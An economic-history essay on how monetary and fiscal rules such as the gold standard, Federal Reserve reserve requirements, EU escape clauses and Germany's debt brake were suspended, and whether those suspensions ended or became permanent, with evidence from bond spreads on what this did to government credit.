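When an American reserve bank's gold fell below 40 per cent of its notes, the bank had to pay a tax of up to 1 per cent a year on the shortfall. Below 32.5 per cent, the rate rose by at least 1.5 percentage points for every further 2.5 points, or part of 2.5 points, that the reserve fell. A bank with gold worth 27.5 per cent of its notes would pay at least 3 per cent. The Reichsbank had been free to absorb its tax and keep lending at low rates, but an American reserve bank had to add the tax to the interest rates it charged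 borrowers.

On 3 March 1933, with depositors across the country withdrawing cash and gold, the Board suspended the requirements for 30 days. The New York reserve bank's reserves had fallen to about 24 per cent. The suspension allowed it to keep paying out gold but did not give people a reason to stop withdrawing it. Within three days President Franklin Roosevelt had closed every bank in the country, and on 7 March the Board ordered five other reserve banks to lend to New York. After the banks reopened, people brought their gold and notes back, and reserves recovered. The 40 per cent requirement remained in law until 1945, when Congress reduced it to 25 per cent.

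The reserve requirement therefore survived, although Roosevelt's gold measures that spring lasted much longer than the suspension. The exit was too small for the emergency because it dealt with a shortage of reserves, while the public was trying to turn its money into gold. The Board can still suspend reserve requirements for 30 days and renew the suspension for 15, but the law no longer includes a tax.

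### Britain's two-year limit

Britain finally wrote an exit into its own law with the Currency and Bank Notes Act 1928, which set the limit on notes without gold behind them at £260 million. If the Bank of England asked for more, the Treasury could authorise a higher amount for up to six months. It could renew the authorisation, but not beyond two years from the original date unless Parliament agreed. It had to inform both Houses each time. The Act included no tax and needed none to stop the Bank from profiting, because all profits from issuing notes now went to the Treasury.

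The Treasury first used this power on 1 August 1931, when it raised the limit by £15 million during a run on the pound. It kept renewing the increase until the end of March 1933, four months before it would have had to go to Parliament, and then let the limit fall back to £260 million. The limit on notes was supposed to protect Britain's promise to exchange pounds for gold, but Britain had stopped doing so in September 1931 and never resumed.

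The limit did not last long either. Parliament reset it at £300 million early in 1939. When war began that September, the government moved almost all the Bank's gold into a Treasury account and raised the limit to £580 million. After that the limit mostly followed the public's demand for notes instead of restraining it.

### The European Union's escape clauses

Fiscal rules differ from monetary rules in that they limit how much a government borrows, and people can't enforce them by making demands at a bank. A government that breaks one may face no consequences for years. Fiscal rules are still informative here because governments wrote exits into them in advance and have used those exits heavily since 2020. In Germany, a court could also stop misuse of the exit, which was not true of any of the monetary exits above.

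European Union rules set reference values of 3 per cent of national income for a government's annual deficit and 60 per cent for its debt. Since 2011 they have included a general escape clause, which lets all member states depart from the required path during a severe economic downturn in the euro area or the EU as a whole. Departures must not endanger the sustainability of public finances in the medium term. On 20 March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses across Europe, the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed using the clause. Finance ministers agreed three days later.

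The clause had no end date. In March 2021 the Commission said it would decide whether to end it mainly by whether EU output had returned to its level at the end of 2019. Output reached that level in the second half of 2021, but the Commission had already said the clause would apply throughout 2022. In May 2022 it extended the clause to the end of 2023, citing the war in Ukraine and high energy prices. It was forecasting growth of 2.7 per cent for 2022, which is hard to call a severe downturn. The war was an emergency, but not the kind the clause described. Bordo and Kydland's test is whether the original plan included the bad outcome, and that counts against the extension.

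The clause ended on schedule after 2023, and in July 2024 the EU opened deficit procedures against seven countries, including France and Italy. But the debt rule that returned was weaker than the one governments had suspended. The old rule required a country to reduce its debt above 60 per cent of national income by a twentieth each year, which meant 4.5 percentage points a year for a country with debt of 150 per cent. The reform of April 2024 replaced this requirement with multi-year spending plans, under which heavily indebted countries must reduce their debt by an average of at least one point a year. The new rule may still be more credible, because few people had expected Italy to meet the old target.

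The reform put tighter limits on the exit. The general clause now lasts for one year at a time, and each extension needs a new decision by the Council, which represents the member governments. A separate national escape clause lets one country depart from its spending path because of exceptional circumstances outside its control. The country has to request it, the Commission has to recommend it, and the Council has to set a time limit.

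In March 2025 the Commission invited governments to use the national clause together to raise defence spending. Each could exceed its spending path by up to 1.5 per cent of national income a year from 2025 to 2028, provided the extra money funded that increase. By October 2025 the Council had approved this for 16 of the 27 countries, including Germany. France, Italy and Spain had not asked to use it. All three had debts above 100 per cent of national income, so they may have worried more about how their lenders would react than about the EU's rules.

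In late 2026 this clause still has two years to run. Ending it will be harder than ending one used for a pandemic, because governments intend to keep their defence spending high after 2028. They will then have to raise taxes or cut other spending to fit it within their normal paths. The clause gives them time to do this but does not make it easier.

### Germany's debt brake

Germany's constitution has limited federal borrowing since 2009 through a rule called the debt brake. It allowed the federal government a deficit of up to 0.35 per cent of national income, adjusted for the state of the economy. The rule has a written exit for natural disasters and for unusual emergencies that are beyond the state's control and seriously harm its finances. To use the exit, a majority of all members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, must vote for it and adopt a plan for repaying the extra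 debt.

The Bundestag used this exit every year from 2020 to 2023, first for the pandemic and then also for the energy crisis that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The repayment plan was supposed to discourage use of the exit, but the Bundestag put repayment off. In March 2020 it had planned to repay that year's emergency debt over twenty years from 2023. It later combined the debts of 2020 to 2022 and moved the start to 2028, with the last payment due in 2058, which leaves repayment mostly to members who did not vote for the borrowing.

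In 2021 the government turned out not to need €60 billion that it had permission to borrow for the pandemic. A new coalition under Chancellor Olaf Scholz transferred this borrowing permission to a climate fund for use in later years. The Bundestag approved the transfer in January 2022, through a supplementary budget for the year that had just ended. Members of the opposition Christian Democrats and their Bavarian allies challenged it in the Federal Constitutional Court.

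On 15 November 2023 the Court struck down the supplementary budget for three reasons:

- Parliament had not explained well enough how the climate spending was a response to the pandemic.
- Emergency borrowing has to be used in the year for which parliament declared the emergency, so the government could not store it for later.
- Parliament had passed the budget after the year was over.

The Court left parliament some freedom to judge which measures an emergency required. But it said that the further back the emergency lay, the more fully parliament had to justify spending in response to it. This addressed a weakness in most of the exits in this section. A genuine emergency can later become an excuse, and checking only whether the emergency happened will not reveal this.

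Because of the judgment, the government closed a separate energy fund that relied on stored borrowing, and in December 2023 the Bundestag declared an emergency for the year that was nearly over. It passed the 2024 budget without declaring an emergency, so the debt brake applied again after four years of suspension. In November 2024 Scholz wanted another emergency declaration because of the war in Ukraine. When his finance minister, Christian Lindner, refused, Scholz dismissed him and the coalition collapsed.

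The Christian Democrats won the election of February 2025 and within weeks agreed to change the rule they had defended in court. Amending the constitution takes a two-thirds majority in both houses. The parties backing the change would not have had that majority in the newly elected Bundestag, so they passed the amendment through the outgoing one in March. Defence and some other security spending above 1 per cent of national income no longer counts towards the limit. A €500 billion fund for infrastructure and climate protection, to be committed over twelve years, is also exempt, and the German states may now run small deficits.

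The defence exemption has no end date, so for that spending the amendment abandoned the limit rather than suspending it. The old limit still applies to most of the ordinary budget. The federal government planned about €98 billion of new borrowing in its 2026 budget, or more than €180 billion including the special funds, without declaring an emergency. The 0.35 per cent limit alone would have allowed roughly €15 billion. In September 2025 an expert commission began work on a further reform.

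### Which exits closed again?

| Exit | Trigger | Who decides | Price | Time limit | Outside review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reichsbank, 1875 | None | The bank | 5% a year | None | None |
| US emergency currency, as used in 1914 | Treasury's judgement | Treasury, then each bank | 3% a year, rising to 6% | Act expired in 1915 | None |
| Federal Reserve, 1913 | None stated | The Board | Tax that rose with the shortfall | 30 days, then 15 at a time | None |
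| Britain, 1928 | Request from the Bank | Treasury | None | Six months at a time, two years in all | Parliament, after two years |
| EU general clause, as used in 2020 | Severe downturn | Commission and ministers | None | None at first, now one year at a time | None in practice |
| EU national clause, for defence | Exceptional circumstances | Council, at a country's request | None | Four years | Commission's assessment |
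| German debt brake | Disaster or unusual emergency | Majority of all Bundestag members | Repayment plan | One budget year | Constitutional Court |

Charging for the use of an exit helped to restore the rule when the people who used the exit had to pay soon. American bankers paid their tax within months. The Reichsbank's managers did not pay its tax themselves, and the Bundestag postponed its repayments by years.

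Time limits had mixed results. The American emergency currency ended on its final date, but by then another institution was ready to serve the same purpose. The British increase ended before its deadline, perhaps partly because the Treasury would otherwise have had to ask Parliament. Limits were weaker when the body that declared the emergency could also renew it. The Bundestag declared an emergency four years in a row, and only the Court's judgment made the yearly limit a serious obstacle.

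How long the need lasted seems to have mattered more than any of these features. The rule came back unchanged when the need passed within months, as in 1914 and 1933, but lawmakers rewrote it when the need looked permanent. The Reichstag did this in 1899 because the economy had grown, and Germany did it in 2025 because it expected to spend more on defence for many years. A government that uses an escape clause for a lasting need will eventually have to change either its plans or the rule.

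Strict review can force that choice earlier. If the Court had let the government save emergency borrowing rights for later years, Germany might have kept the debt brake unchanged on paper for years while getting around it. Because the Court refused, supporters of more borrowing had to win a two-thirds vote in public. The change weakened the rule, but lenders and voters could see exactly what had changed.

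## When did a temporary suspension become permanent?

New Zealand stopped exchanging banknotes for gold in August 1914, when it entered the First World War. The suspension was supposed to last a month. The government extended it, and according to *A forgotten result of World War One* (2015), on the economics blog Croaking Cassandra, New Zealanders never regained the right to exchange their notes for gold.

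Larger countries later did much the same. Britain in 1931 and the United States in 1933 and 1971 suspended gold payments in terms that left room for a return, but neither country restored the old promise. Britain had already returned to gold in 1925, and the harm this did to its economy helps explain why it did not try again.

### Britain's wartime suspension

From August 1914 Britain was on the gold standard in law only. The Bank of England took over all gold imports, and officials pressed bankers and bullion brokers not to send gold abroad, as Officer's *Gold Standard* explains. The Treasury issued paper notes to replace gold coins. Sawyer's *Mr Churchill, Mr Keynes and the UK's Re-Entry...* (2025) reports that by 1918 £184 million of these notes were in circulation, backed by £28.5 million of gold.

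For much of the war the government also sold dollars at about $4.76 to the pound, close to the old parity of $4.86. This support ended in the spring of 1919, and by February 1920 the pound had fallen to $3.18. The government banned unlicensed gold exports, first under its war powers and then under the *Gold and Silver (Export Control) Act, 1920*.

That Act, and the suspension with it, was due to expire at the end of 1925. An official committee under Walter Cunliffe, a former Governor of the Bank, had already recommended a return to gold and listed what had to happen first: an end to government borrowing, higher interest rates whenever gold was leaving the country, and a legal limit on notes not backed by gold. Both main parties, the trade unions and the City of London supported the return.

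### The return of 1925 and its cost

Prices had risen so much during the war that returning to the old parity required them to fall sharply. Skidelsky (1998) reports in *The First 100 Years* that wholesale prices halved between 1920 and 1923 and weekly wage rates fell by 29 per cent. Unemployment averaged 11.5 per cent in 1921 and 1922, according to the economic historian Nicholas Crafts in a VoxEU article.

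Winston Churchill, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, doubted that the return to gold was wise. In March 1925 he gave a dinner at which officials argued for it and the economist John Maynard Keynes argued against it. Reginald McKenna, a former Chancellor, also came as a critic. He concluded that Churchill had to go back, "but it will be hell". On 28 April Churchill told the Commons that the export ban would lapse and that the Bank could export gold from that day. According to Hansard, he explained that the 1920 Act had obliged ministers to choose between renewing the ban and letting it end.

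The return to gold restored the prewar price, but ordinary people could no longer exchange their notes for gold. The Bank's only obligation was to sell bars of about 400 ounces, which cost roughly £1,700 each. It did not have to pay out coin "until otherwise provided by Proclamation", and no proclamation ever came, so a supposedly temporary restriction became permanent.

The pound was about 10 per cent too expensive at $4.86. In *The Economic Consequences of Mr. Churchill* (1925), Keynes explained how this hurt exporters. Suppose a mine sells a load of coal abroad for $4,860. With the pound 10 per cent below parity, the mine receives about £1,111, but at parity it receives only £1,000. It pays its miners in pounds, so it must cut wages, raise its dollar price or lose money. Mine owners demanded lower pay and longer hours, and in 1926 the miners went on strike for months and lost.

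Unemployment averaged 8.4 per cent from 1925 to 1929, twice the 1913 rate. Among workers covered by national insurance, the rate was 5.9 per cent in London and the South East, 19.3 per cent in Wales and 30.5 per cent in shipbuilding.

The return also made the war debt harder to repay. Crafts gives figures for 1923, when the debt was 176 per cent of national income and carried interest of about 4.5 per cent. Prices fell by 8 per cent that year, so the real burden of the debt grew by about 12.5 per cent, while the economy grew by only 3.4 per cent. To stop the debt from growing faster than the economy, the government needed a budget surplus, before interest payments, of about 16 per cent of national income. It ran one of almost 9 per cent, which was very large but well short of what it needed. Between 1921 and 1929 the surplus averaged 7 per cent a year, but the debt still rose from 147 to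 158 per cent of national income.

The decision of 1925 explains only part of this. Sawyer notes that unemployment was already 7.9 per cent in 1924 and changed little afterwards, and Crafts thinks most of the damage came from the fall in prices before the return. Britain had also lost export markets to Japan and the United States. But prices had fallen partly because the government was preparing to go back, so the promise began to do harm years before Churchill's speech.

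The benefits were smaller than supporters had hoped. Andrew Bailey, the Governor of the Bank of England, notes in *Revisiting the Norman Conquest of $4.86* (2025) that countries returning at their old parities borrowed more cheaply. Countries that returned at a lower parity gained slightly more, although he adds that the evidence is open to interpretation. Britain's return lasted six years, while the American return of 1879 lasted more than fifty. Bordo attributes the difference to the international system each country rejoined. In the late 1920s France and the United States took in large amounts of gold without letting their prices rise, so countries like Britain had to adjust instead.

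### September 1931

In May 1931 the largest bank in Austria failed. The panic spread to Germany, where London banks had lent heavily, and then to London. According to Hansard, Philip Snowden, then Chancellor, told the Commons on 21 September that Britain had lost over £200 million in gold and foreign currency in two months, including nearly £18 million on Friday 18 September and over £10 million the next morning.

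On the Saturday, the Bank of England asked ministers to release it from its duty to sell gold. The ministers told it to restrict sales at once and promised a bill to indemnify it, which Parliament passed on the Monday. Snowden acknowledged that the Bank still had gold, but argued that selling more would reward those who had shown the least confidence in the pound at the expense of those who had not withdrawn their money.

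A Treasury press notice, reproduced in The National Archives' *Going off gold*, described the suspension as "for the time being", and Snowden told MPs that it was temporary. The *Gold Standard (Amendment) Act, 1931* ended the Bank's duty to sell gold "unless and until His Majesty by Proclamation otherwise directs". It set no date or condition for such a proclamation. The only time limit, of six months, applied to the Treasury's emergency powers over foreign exchange. *The Times* misread this and reported that the suspension itself would last six months.

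Morrison (2016), in *Shocking Intellectual Austerity*, argues that the Bank suspended payments by choice. The Governor, Montagu Norman, had collapsed from nervous strain in July, and his deputy, Ernest Harvey, was in charge. Harvey had not raised the Bank's interest rate above 4.5 per cent, although it had reached 6.5 per cent in 1929. He expected the coming election to bring in opponents of gold, so he suspended payments while gold's supporters were in office and could restore them. Morrison also reports that Harvey turned down a further French credit of £50 million.

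Morrison shows that the Bank had not tried everything, but it is less clear whether the untried measures would have worked. The French credit would have lasted about three days at Friday's rate of loss.

Harvey misjudged the election. In October the Conservatives won 470 seats on a promise of a stable currency, so the supporters of gold had enough votes to restore the gold standard. By then, however, they had begun to change their minds. Ministers had warned that the pound would collapse as the German mark had in 1923. The pound fell to $3.40 in the first week and later to $3.23, but it then settled between $3.40 and $3.80, and there was no runaway inflation.

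In December Norman told the government that Britain should eventually return to gold, but only after meeting conditions that included a trade surplus and competitive prices. Nobody turned these conditions into law. The new Chancellor, Neville Chamberlain, kept postponing the return while the Bank cut its interest rate from 6 per cent to 2 per cent by July 1932. Cheap loans helped start a housing boom. Unemployment peaked at 17 per cent in 1932 and had halved by 1937. Most ministers would never have dared to try leaving gold by choice, but they liked the results.

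### Roosevelt's new price for gold

President Franklin Roosevelt took the United States off gold in steps. On 5 April 1933 he ordered people and businesses to sell their gold to the government at the old price of $20.67 an ounce. On 20 April he banned gold exports "until further order", and the dollar lost almost 10 per cent of its value against the pound in a day. From October the government bought newly mined gold at prices it kept raising. On 31 January 1934 Roosevelt fixed the price at $35, which cut the dollar's gold content by 41 per cent. Foreign governments could buy gold at the new price, but Americans could not.

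Many American contracts contained a gold clause, a promise to pay in gold dollars of a stated weight. Lenders had used them since the Civil War to protect themselves if the government reduced the dollar's value. With gold at $35 an ounce, a borrower who owed $1,000 under a gold clause would have had to pay $1,693. The administration estimated that gold clauses covered $120 billion of debt, $100 billion of it private, when national income was about $66 billion. Enforcing them would have ruined many borrowers. On 5 June 1933 Congress cancelled all gold clauses, past and future, including those in the government's own bonds.

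The Supreme Court decided the Gold Clause Cases five to four for the government on 18 February 1935. In *Norman v. Baltimore & Ohio Railroad Co* (1935), a case about a railway bond, it ruled that Congress could cancel private gold clauses that interfered with its power over money.

*Perry v. United States* was about the government's own promise to pay in gold. John Perry held a $10,000 war bond issued in 1918 and asked for $16,931.25, the value of the promised gold at the new price. The U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had violated the Constitution. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes wrote that the power to borrow would otherwise rest on "a vain promise". But the Court awarded Perry nothing, because he had not shown that $10,000 in paper money bought any less than the gold coins would have. Congress could lawfully stop people from exporting gold or trading it freely, so the coins would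 have been worth only their face value to him.

The reasoning is partly circular, because the government had closed the market in which Perry's gold would have been worth more. But American prices were lower in 1934 than in 1918, so his $10,000 bought more than it had when the government issued the bond. The Court declared the promise binding but gave lenders no way to enforce it.

### What it cost the Treasury to borrow

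Edwards, Longstaff and Garcia Marin (2015), in *The U.S. Debt Restructuring of 1933*, found very little sign that the government paid more to borrow after cancelling its promise to lenders. Investors' offers to buy new Treasury bonds were as plentiful as before. Holders of the altered bonds were only slightly less willing to exchange them for new ones when they matured. By early 1935 the Treasury had issued about $16.5 billion of debt without gold clauses.

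Bonds with the cancelled clauses still traded, so their yields show what investors thought the clause was worth. Before the devaluation, their yields did not differ significantly from those of new bonds without the clause. Afterwards, the Treasury paid 0.04 to 0.08 percentage points more on bonds without it, or 40 to 80 cents a year on a $1,000 bond. The gap persisted after the Court's ruling. Edwards and colleagues suggest some investors thought that gold might return one day or that the Court might reverse itself.

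Private lenders may even have gained. The economist Randall Kroszner found that company bond prices rose along with share prices in the days around the ruling, according to Chicago Booth's *Is It Better to Forgive than Receive?* A lender who gives up a claim to $1,693 may be better off if the borrower can then pay $1,000 instead of going bankrupt.

Low borrowing costs do not prove that the government's promises were as credible as before. Britain had already left the gold standard, Americans could no longer hold gold, and safe investments were scarce in a depression, so lenders who were unhappy with the Treasury had few better alternatives.

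Sebastian Edwards, who wrote a book on the episode, calls it "an excusable default", according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Book Review*. Grossman and Van Huyck used this term for defaults that lenders had allowed for beforehand. The term fits badly here, because lenders had written gold clauses into contracts precisely to rule out such a loss. The emergency also fails Bordo and Schwartz's test, since many economists now blame the depression largely on the Federal Reserve's own policy. Lenders seem to have forgiven the government because the alternative was worse, not because they had agreed to the default in advance.

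### Nixon's temporary suspension

In 1944, governments agreed to the Bretton Woods system of fixed exchange rates. Under it, the United States promised to sell gold at $35 an ounce to foreign governments and central banks, but not to private holders of dollars.

Growing trade required more dollars abroad, and foreign central banks could exchange the dollars they held for American gold. The US gold stock fell from about $25 billion around 1950 to about $10 billion in mid-1971, when foreign governments and central banks held roughly three times that amount in dollars. If several of them had asked for gold at once, the United States could not have paid.

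On 15 August 1971 President Richard Nixon announced on television that he had told the Treasury "to suspend temporarily the convertibility of the dollar". He did not need a vote in Congress, because the promise to convert dollars rested largely on a Treasury undertaking to the International Monetary Fund (IMF). He also put a 10 per cent surcharge on many imports, mainly to press other countries to raise the value of their currencies.

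That December, ten leading industrial countries met at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington and agreed on new exchange rates. The United States raised the official price of gold to $38 and dropped the surcharge. The agreement restored fixed rates for a while, but the United States did not agree to sell gold at the new price. A foreign central bank that accumulated dollars could still only hold them or sell them for other currencies.

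Britain let the pound float in June 1972. The United States raised the gold price again in February 1973, to $42.22, and within weeks the main European currencies were floating against the dollar. An IMF committee spent two years designing a reformed system of fixed rates and gave up in 1974, after oil prices had soared. In 1978 an amendment to the IMF's rules barred members from tying their currencies to gold. The Treasury still values its gold at $42.22, which remains the price in American law, but nobody can buy gold from the Treasury at that price.

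### Was it right to abandon gold?

In the 1930s, countries that left gold early generally recovered sooner. *Exchange Rates and Economic Recovery in the 1930s* (1985), by Barry Eichengreen and Jeffrey Sachs, compared ten European countries between 1929 and 1935 and showed that industrial output had generally recovered further where the currency had lost more of its gold value. Britain and the Scandinavian countries devalued in 1931 and did well, while France stayed on gold until 1936 and did badly. A cheaper currency helped exporters, and a central bank that no longer had to defend its gold could lower interest rates.

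Ten countries are a small sample, and they did not leave gold at random, so the governments that left early may also have been better at managing recovery in other ways. Morrison's account weakens this objection for Britain, because if the country left through Harvey's misjudgement, wiser government does not explain its recovery. Another objection is that devaluation takes trade from other countries. Twenty-five countries devalued after Britain, and others raised tariffs. Eichengreen and Sachs accepted that a country's devaluation could hurt its neighbours, but argued that if all had devalued together, all could have increased their money supplies and recovered faster.

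In *Recovery of 1933*, Jacobson, Leeper and Preston go further and argue that the American recovery depended on Roosevelt not promising to return to gold. Under the gold standard, a government that borrowed more would eventually have to raise taxes to repay the debt in dollars of fixed gold value. If it borrowed $1 billion for relief, people who expected $1 billion in extra taxes would save some of the money to pay them. After April 1933 the government owed paper dollars, and Roosevelt was running deficits to raise prices. People who expected higher prices instead of higher taxes had a reason to spend right away, which helped to raise prices.

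A promise to restore the gold price of $20.67 would have worked against this. If prices rise by 10 per cent and people expect the old gold price to reverse the rise over five years, they expect prices to fall by nearly 2 per cent a year. A loan at 3 per cent then costs a borrower almost 5 per cent in real terms, and anyone thinking of buying a machine or a house has a reason to wait. During the Napoleonic Wars, the expectation that the old parity would return had helped the British government because it was selling bonds. Roosevelt was trying to end a slump, so he wanted people to expect that the old parity would not return.

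According to a commentary from AIER, an American economic research institute, this account is plausible but not conclusive. Andrew Jalil and Gisela Rua offer a different explanation in a paper discussed in Uneasy Money's *A New Paper on the Short, But Sweet, 1933 Recovery...* (2015). They looked at the days in 1933 when news led people to expect inflation, such as Roosevelt's call in June for a return to 1926 prices. Each time, shares rose significantly and the dollar fell. On this evidence, expected inflation was the main cause, whatever role the deficits played.

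*Change of Monetary Regime, Contracts, and Prices* (Edwards, 2019) likewise found that commodity prices reacted strongly to both policy announcements and the legal proceedings over gold clauses.

These explanations differ on deficits, but both depend on people believing that the old price of gold would not soon return. The timing of the recovery is a stronger challenge, because share prices jumped by 15 per cent on 15 March 1933, when the New York Stock Exchange reopened after the bank closures, five weeks before Roosevelt banned gold exports. Reopening the banks must have caused some of the recovery, but it is hard to say how much.

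The case for abandoning the rule is weaker for 1971. The United States probably could not have kept its promise to exchange dollars for gold, but no other rule replaced it for years, and by the end of 1974 American consumer prices were rising at 12 per cent a year. Bordo argues that this inflation persuaded many central banks to commit to stable prices again. New Zealand, which suspended the right to exchange banknotes for gold in 1914 and never restored it, adopted the first formal inflation target in 1990.

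### What the permanent suspensions had in common

Britain's suspension of 1919–25 makes a useful comparison, because the same country suspended the same promise twelve years later and never restored it.

| Suspension | Official words on its end | Legal end date | Published conditions for return | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1919–25 | Export ban lapses at the end of 1925 | Yes | Yes, from the Cunliffe Committee | Return at the old parity |
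| Britain, 1931 | "Unless and until" a proclamation | No | No | No return |
| United States, 1933 | "Until further order" | No | No | $35 an ounce, for foreign governments only |
| United States, 1971 | "Temporarily" | No | No | No return |

In the three later cases, no official body was responsible for restoring the promise. The King could restore it by proclamation on his ministers' advice, and a president could do so by signing an order, but neither ever had to consider whether it was time. The IMF committee of 1972–74 had to design a new system, not end a suspension.

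People had also begun to doubt whether the rule was worth keeping. When Britain in 1819 and the United States in 1875 passed laws to return to gold, most of those in power thought the gold standard was the proper system. After 1931 British ministers had evidence that the country did better without it. Roosevelt wanted higher prices, which the old rule would have prevented. By 1971 the United States had promised more gold than it owned.

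This doubt was probably the main cause, and the missing dates were partly a result of it, since a government that is unsure about returning has little reason to name a day. New Zealand's one-month limit shows that a date alone does not bring a rule back. But the date in the 1920 Act did force a decision. Churchill had to return to gold or ask Parliament for more time, and defend his choice in public. The 1931 Act had no deadline, so Chamberlain could keep postponing the return without asking anyone. A deadline would probably not have restored gold payments, but ministers would have had to admit that they no longer meant to restore them and explain which rule would limit the creation of money instead.

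## Did countries that suspended and returned keep their credit?

Returning to gold at the old parity usually meant years of falling prices. If the theory of the contingent rule is right, lenders saw governments keep their word and in return charged them lower interest afterwards. Several economists who studied old bond prices found such lower rates for the decades before 1914, but others did not, and it is hard to tell whether gold caused them.

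### Four measures of credibility

Most studies measure a country's credit by its yield spread. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys it at today's price. If a British consol yields 3 per cent and an Argentine bond payable in sterling yields 5 per cent, the spread is two percentage points, or 200 basis points. Both bonds pay in sterling, so the spread mainly reflects the risk that Argentina will not pay, and shows very little about whether people trust the peso.

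Calomiris's comparison of gold and paper bonds for the greenback is a better measure of trust in a currency. A government that defaults will probably default on both kinds, so default risk largely cancels out. The exchange rate against parity is a third measure, but it also moves with harvests, trade and war spending.

The fourth is how much a country can borrow. Bordo and Schwartz point out that lenders who cannot tell careful borrowers from reckless ones may refuse to lend at any interest rate, because a high rate attracts the reckless. Yields would then reflect only part of the damage. They therefore looked at capital calls, the money that investors in London actually paid for new foreign securities.

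Suspension did the United States no obvious harm by this measure. Capital calls averaged $145 million a year from 1865 to 1878, when greenbacks were not convertible, and $89 million a year from 1879 to 1914. But the largest increase came in the two years after the Resumption Act of 1875, so investors may have been responding to the promised return to convertibility. British investment in Argentina boomed from 1886 to 1889, soon after the country left gold for the second time, and collapsed after the crisis of 1890. Bordo and Schwartz think political stability and the opening of Argentina's land and resources mattered more to investors than gold did.

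### The record of 21 countries

Bordo and Schwartz divided 21 countries into a core of four (Britain, France, Germany and the United States) and a periphery of 17. They grouped the periphery mostly by geography, so it includes Sweden and Switzerland as well as Chile and Greece. The table compares each country's record before 1914 with what it did after the First World War.

| Record before 1914 | Returned at the old parity | Returned at a lower parity | Did not return |
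|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed on gold once they had joined (14) | Britain, United States, Australia, Canada, Denmark, Norway, Sweden, Netherlands, Switzerland, Japan | France, Germany, Belgium, Finland | None |
| Left gold at least once, or never joined (7) | Argentina (disputed) | Brazil, Chile, Greece, Italy, Portugal | Spain |

Sources disagree about the parity at which Argentina returned to the gold standard in 1927. Bordo and Schwartz record a changed parity, but Obstfeld and Taylor's *Sovereign Risk, Credibility and the Gold Standard* (2003) says it was the prewar one.

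A good record before 1914 made a return at the old parity much more likely, but did not guarantee it. France had returned from both of its nineteenth-century suspensions, but it devalued after the war. The severity of the war probably explains much of this. Five of the ten countries that returned at the old parity had been neutral, while France and Belgium had been the main battlefield in the west and Germany had lost.

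Bordo and Schwartz also compared economic results across four periods. The table separates the eleven richer countries (the Group of Ten and Switzerland) from the other ten. All of the eleven except Italy had stayed on gold until the war, but only four of the other ten had.

| Period | Inflation, richer eleven | Inflation, other ten | Deficit, richer eleven | Deficit, other ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
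| Gold standard, 1881–1913 | 0.6% | 1.6% | 0.4% | 2.7% |
| Between the wars, 1919–38 | −1.1% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |
| Bretton Woods, 1946–70 | 3.5% | 11.2% | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| Floating currencies, 1974–90 | 6.4% | 32.6% | 3.4% | 6.1% |

Inflation is the yearly average, and the deficit is a share of national income. The eleven richer countries did better in every period, even after 1974, when no country had a gold rule to keep, so something other than the rule must explain part of the difference. But the gap in inflation was only one percentage point under the gold standard, compared with 26 points under floating currencies. Argentina and Brazil account for much of the later figure. Still, the rule may have restrained even the countries that kept leaving it, since they had to control their money supply if they hoped to return.

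The weaker countries may also have been unlucky. Many depended on exporting a few crops or minerals, whose prices changed sharply. Bordo and Schwartz estimated the size of supply shocks, such as bad harvests, that governments did not cause. Under the gold standard, these shocks were about 20 to 40 per cent larger in the ten poorer countries than in the eleven richer ones, depending on the averaging method. But luck cannot be the whole explanation, because the four core countries kept to gold through supply shocks more than twice as large as those they faced after 1945. Bordo and Schwartz advise caution about these estimates because they rest on the assumption that changes in demand never affect output permanently.

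### The seal of approval

In *The Gold Standard as a “Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval”*, Bordo and Rockoff (1996) argued that staying on gold showed lenders that a government managed its finances carefully, much as the American magazine's seal marked reliable household products. They studied nine countries that borrowed abroad between 1870 and 1914, chosen to range from constant members of the gold standard to countries that were hardly ever on it.

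They modelled each country's spread over British rates using movements in the whole bond market, the country's economic policies and whether it was on gold at the time. In their main estimate, from 267 observations of gold bonds in seven countries, being on gold reduced the spread by 40 basis points, which saved £40,000 a year on a loan of £10 million.

Bordo reports that, in the same work, countries that had never suspended convertibility paid the lowest premium. The premium was higher for those that had suspended and returned at the old parity, higher still for those that had returned at a lower one, and highest for those that had never kept to gold. The contingent rule predicts this order, except that even countries that returned at the old parity seem to have paid a higher premium for having suspended.

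The ranking rests on very few cases, and most of the best-known examples of a kept promise are missing from the evidence. Of the seven countries in the main test, only the United States suspended gold in a war, returned at the old parity and then stayed on gold until 1914. Britain could not be included because its bonds were the standard of comparison, and its return in 1821 came long before the data begin. Obstfeld and Taylor had to leave France out of their prewar test because it borrowed in its own currency.

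Obstfeld and Taylor repeated the test with more countries and got smaller numbers.

| Test, 1870–1913 | Observations | Reduction in spread from being on gold |
|---|---|---|
| Bordo and Rockoff's seven countries | 308 | 30 basis points |
| More than 20 countries | 892 | 20 |
| The same countries, with defaults treated separately | 892 | 14 |
| Public debt and inflation also included | 563 | 26 |

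All four results are statistically significant, so the data do not fit the view that lenders ignored gold. But the size of the benefit depends on the method. Obstfeld and Taylor's draft of November 2002 put it at 40 to 60 basis points. Two months later, after they began treating defaults separately and made other changes, they estimated "up to 30". Lenders cared much more about whether a country was paying its debts than about whether it was on gold. A full default raised a country's spread by about 165 basis points in the test with 892 observations.

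### Did the old parity still pay in the 1920s?

Rockoff, with Bordo and Edelstein, extended the test to the years after the First World War in *Was Adherence to the Gold Standard a "Good Housekeeping Seal of Approval"*. They used the interest rates on new bonds that foreign governments sold in New York. Countries that returned at the old parity borrowed at rates more than 100 basis points lower, while those that returned at a lower parity gained little.

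Obstfeld and Taylor found nearly the opposite. In their first comparison, a return at the old parity reduced the spread by 38 basis points and a return at a lower one by 62. After they controlled for debt, income and trade, including export prices, the reduction from returning at the old parity fell to between 9 and 14 basis points, too small to distinguish from zero. The reduction from returning at a lower parity was still about 33 basis points.

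Countries like Australia left gold in 1929 and 1930, when the prices of their exports collapsed, and their spreads rose sharply at about the same time. A comparison that ignores export prices would attribute their earlier low spreads to gold, even though the same slump caused both the departures and the higher spreads.

The two studies also used different bonds. The New York data cover new bonds, which governments sell mostly when lenders are willing to buy them. A country that returned at the old parity and then got into trouble probably stopped issuing bonds and dropped out of the data, which would make the old parity look better than it was. Obstfeld and Taylor avoided this problem by using the prices of existing bonds, mostly in London, which people kept trading in bad years. Their evidence is probably better for that reason, although it covers only seven years.

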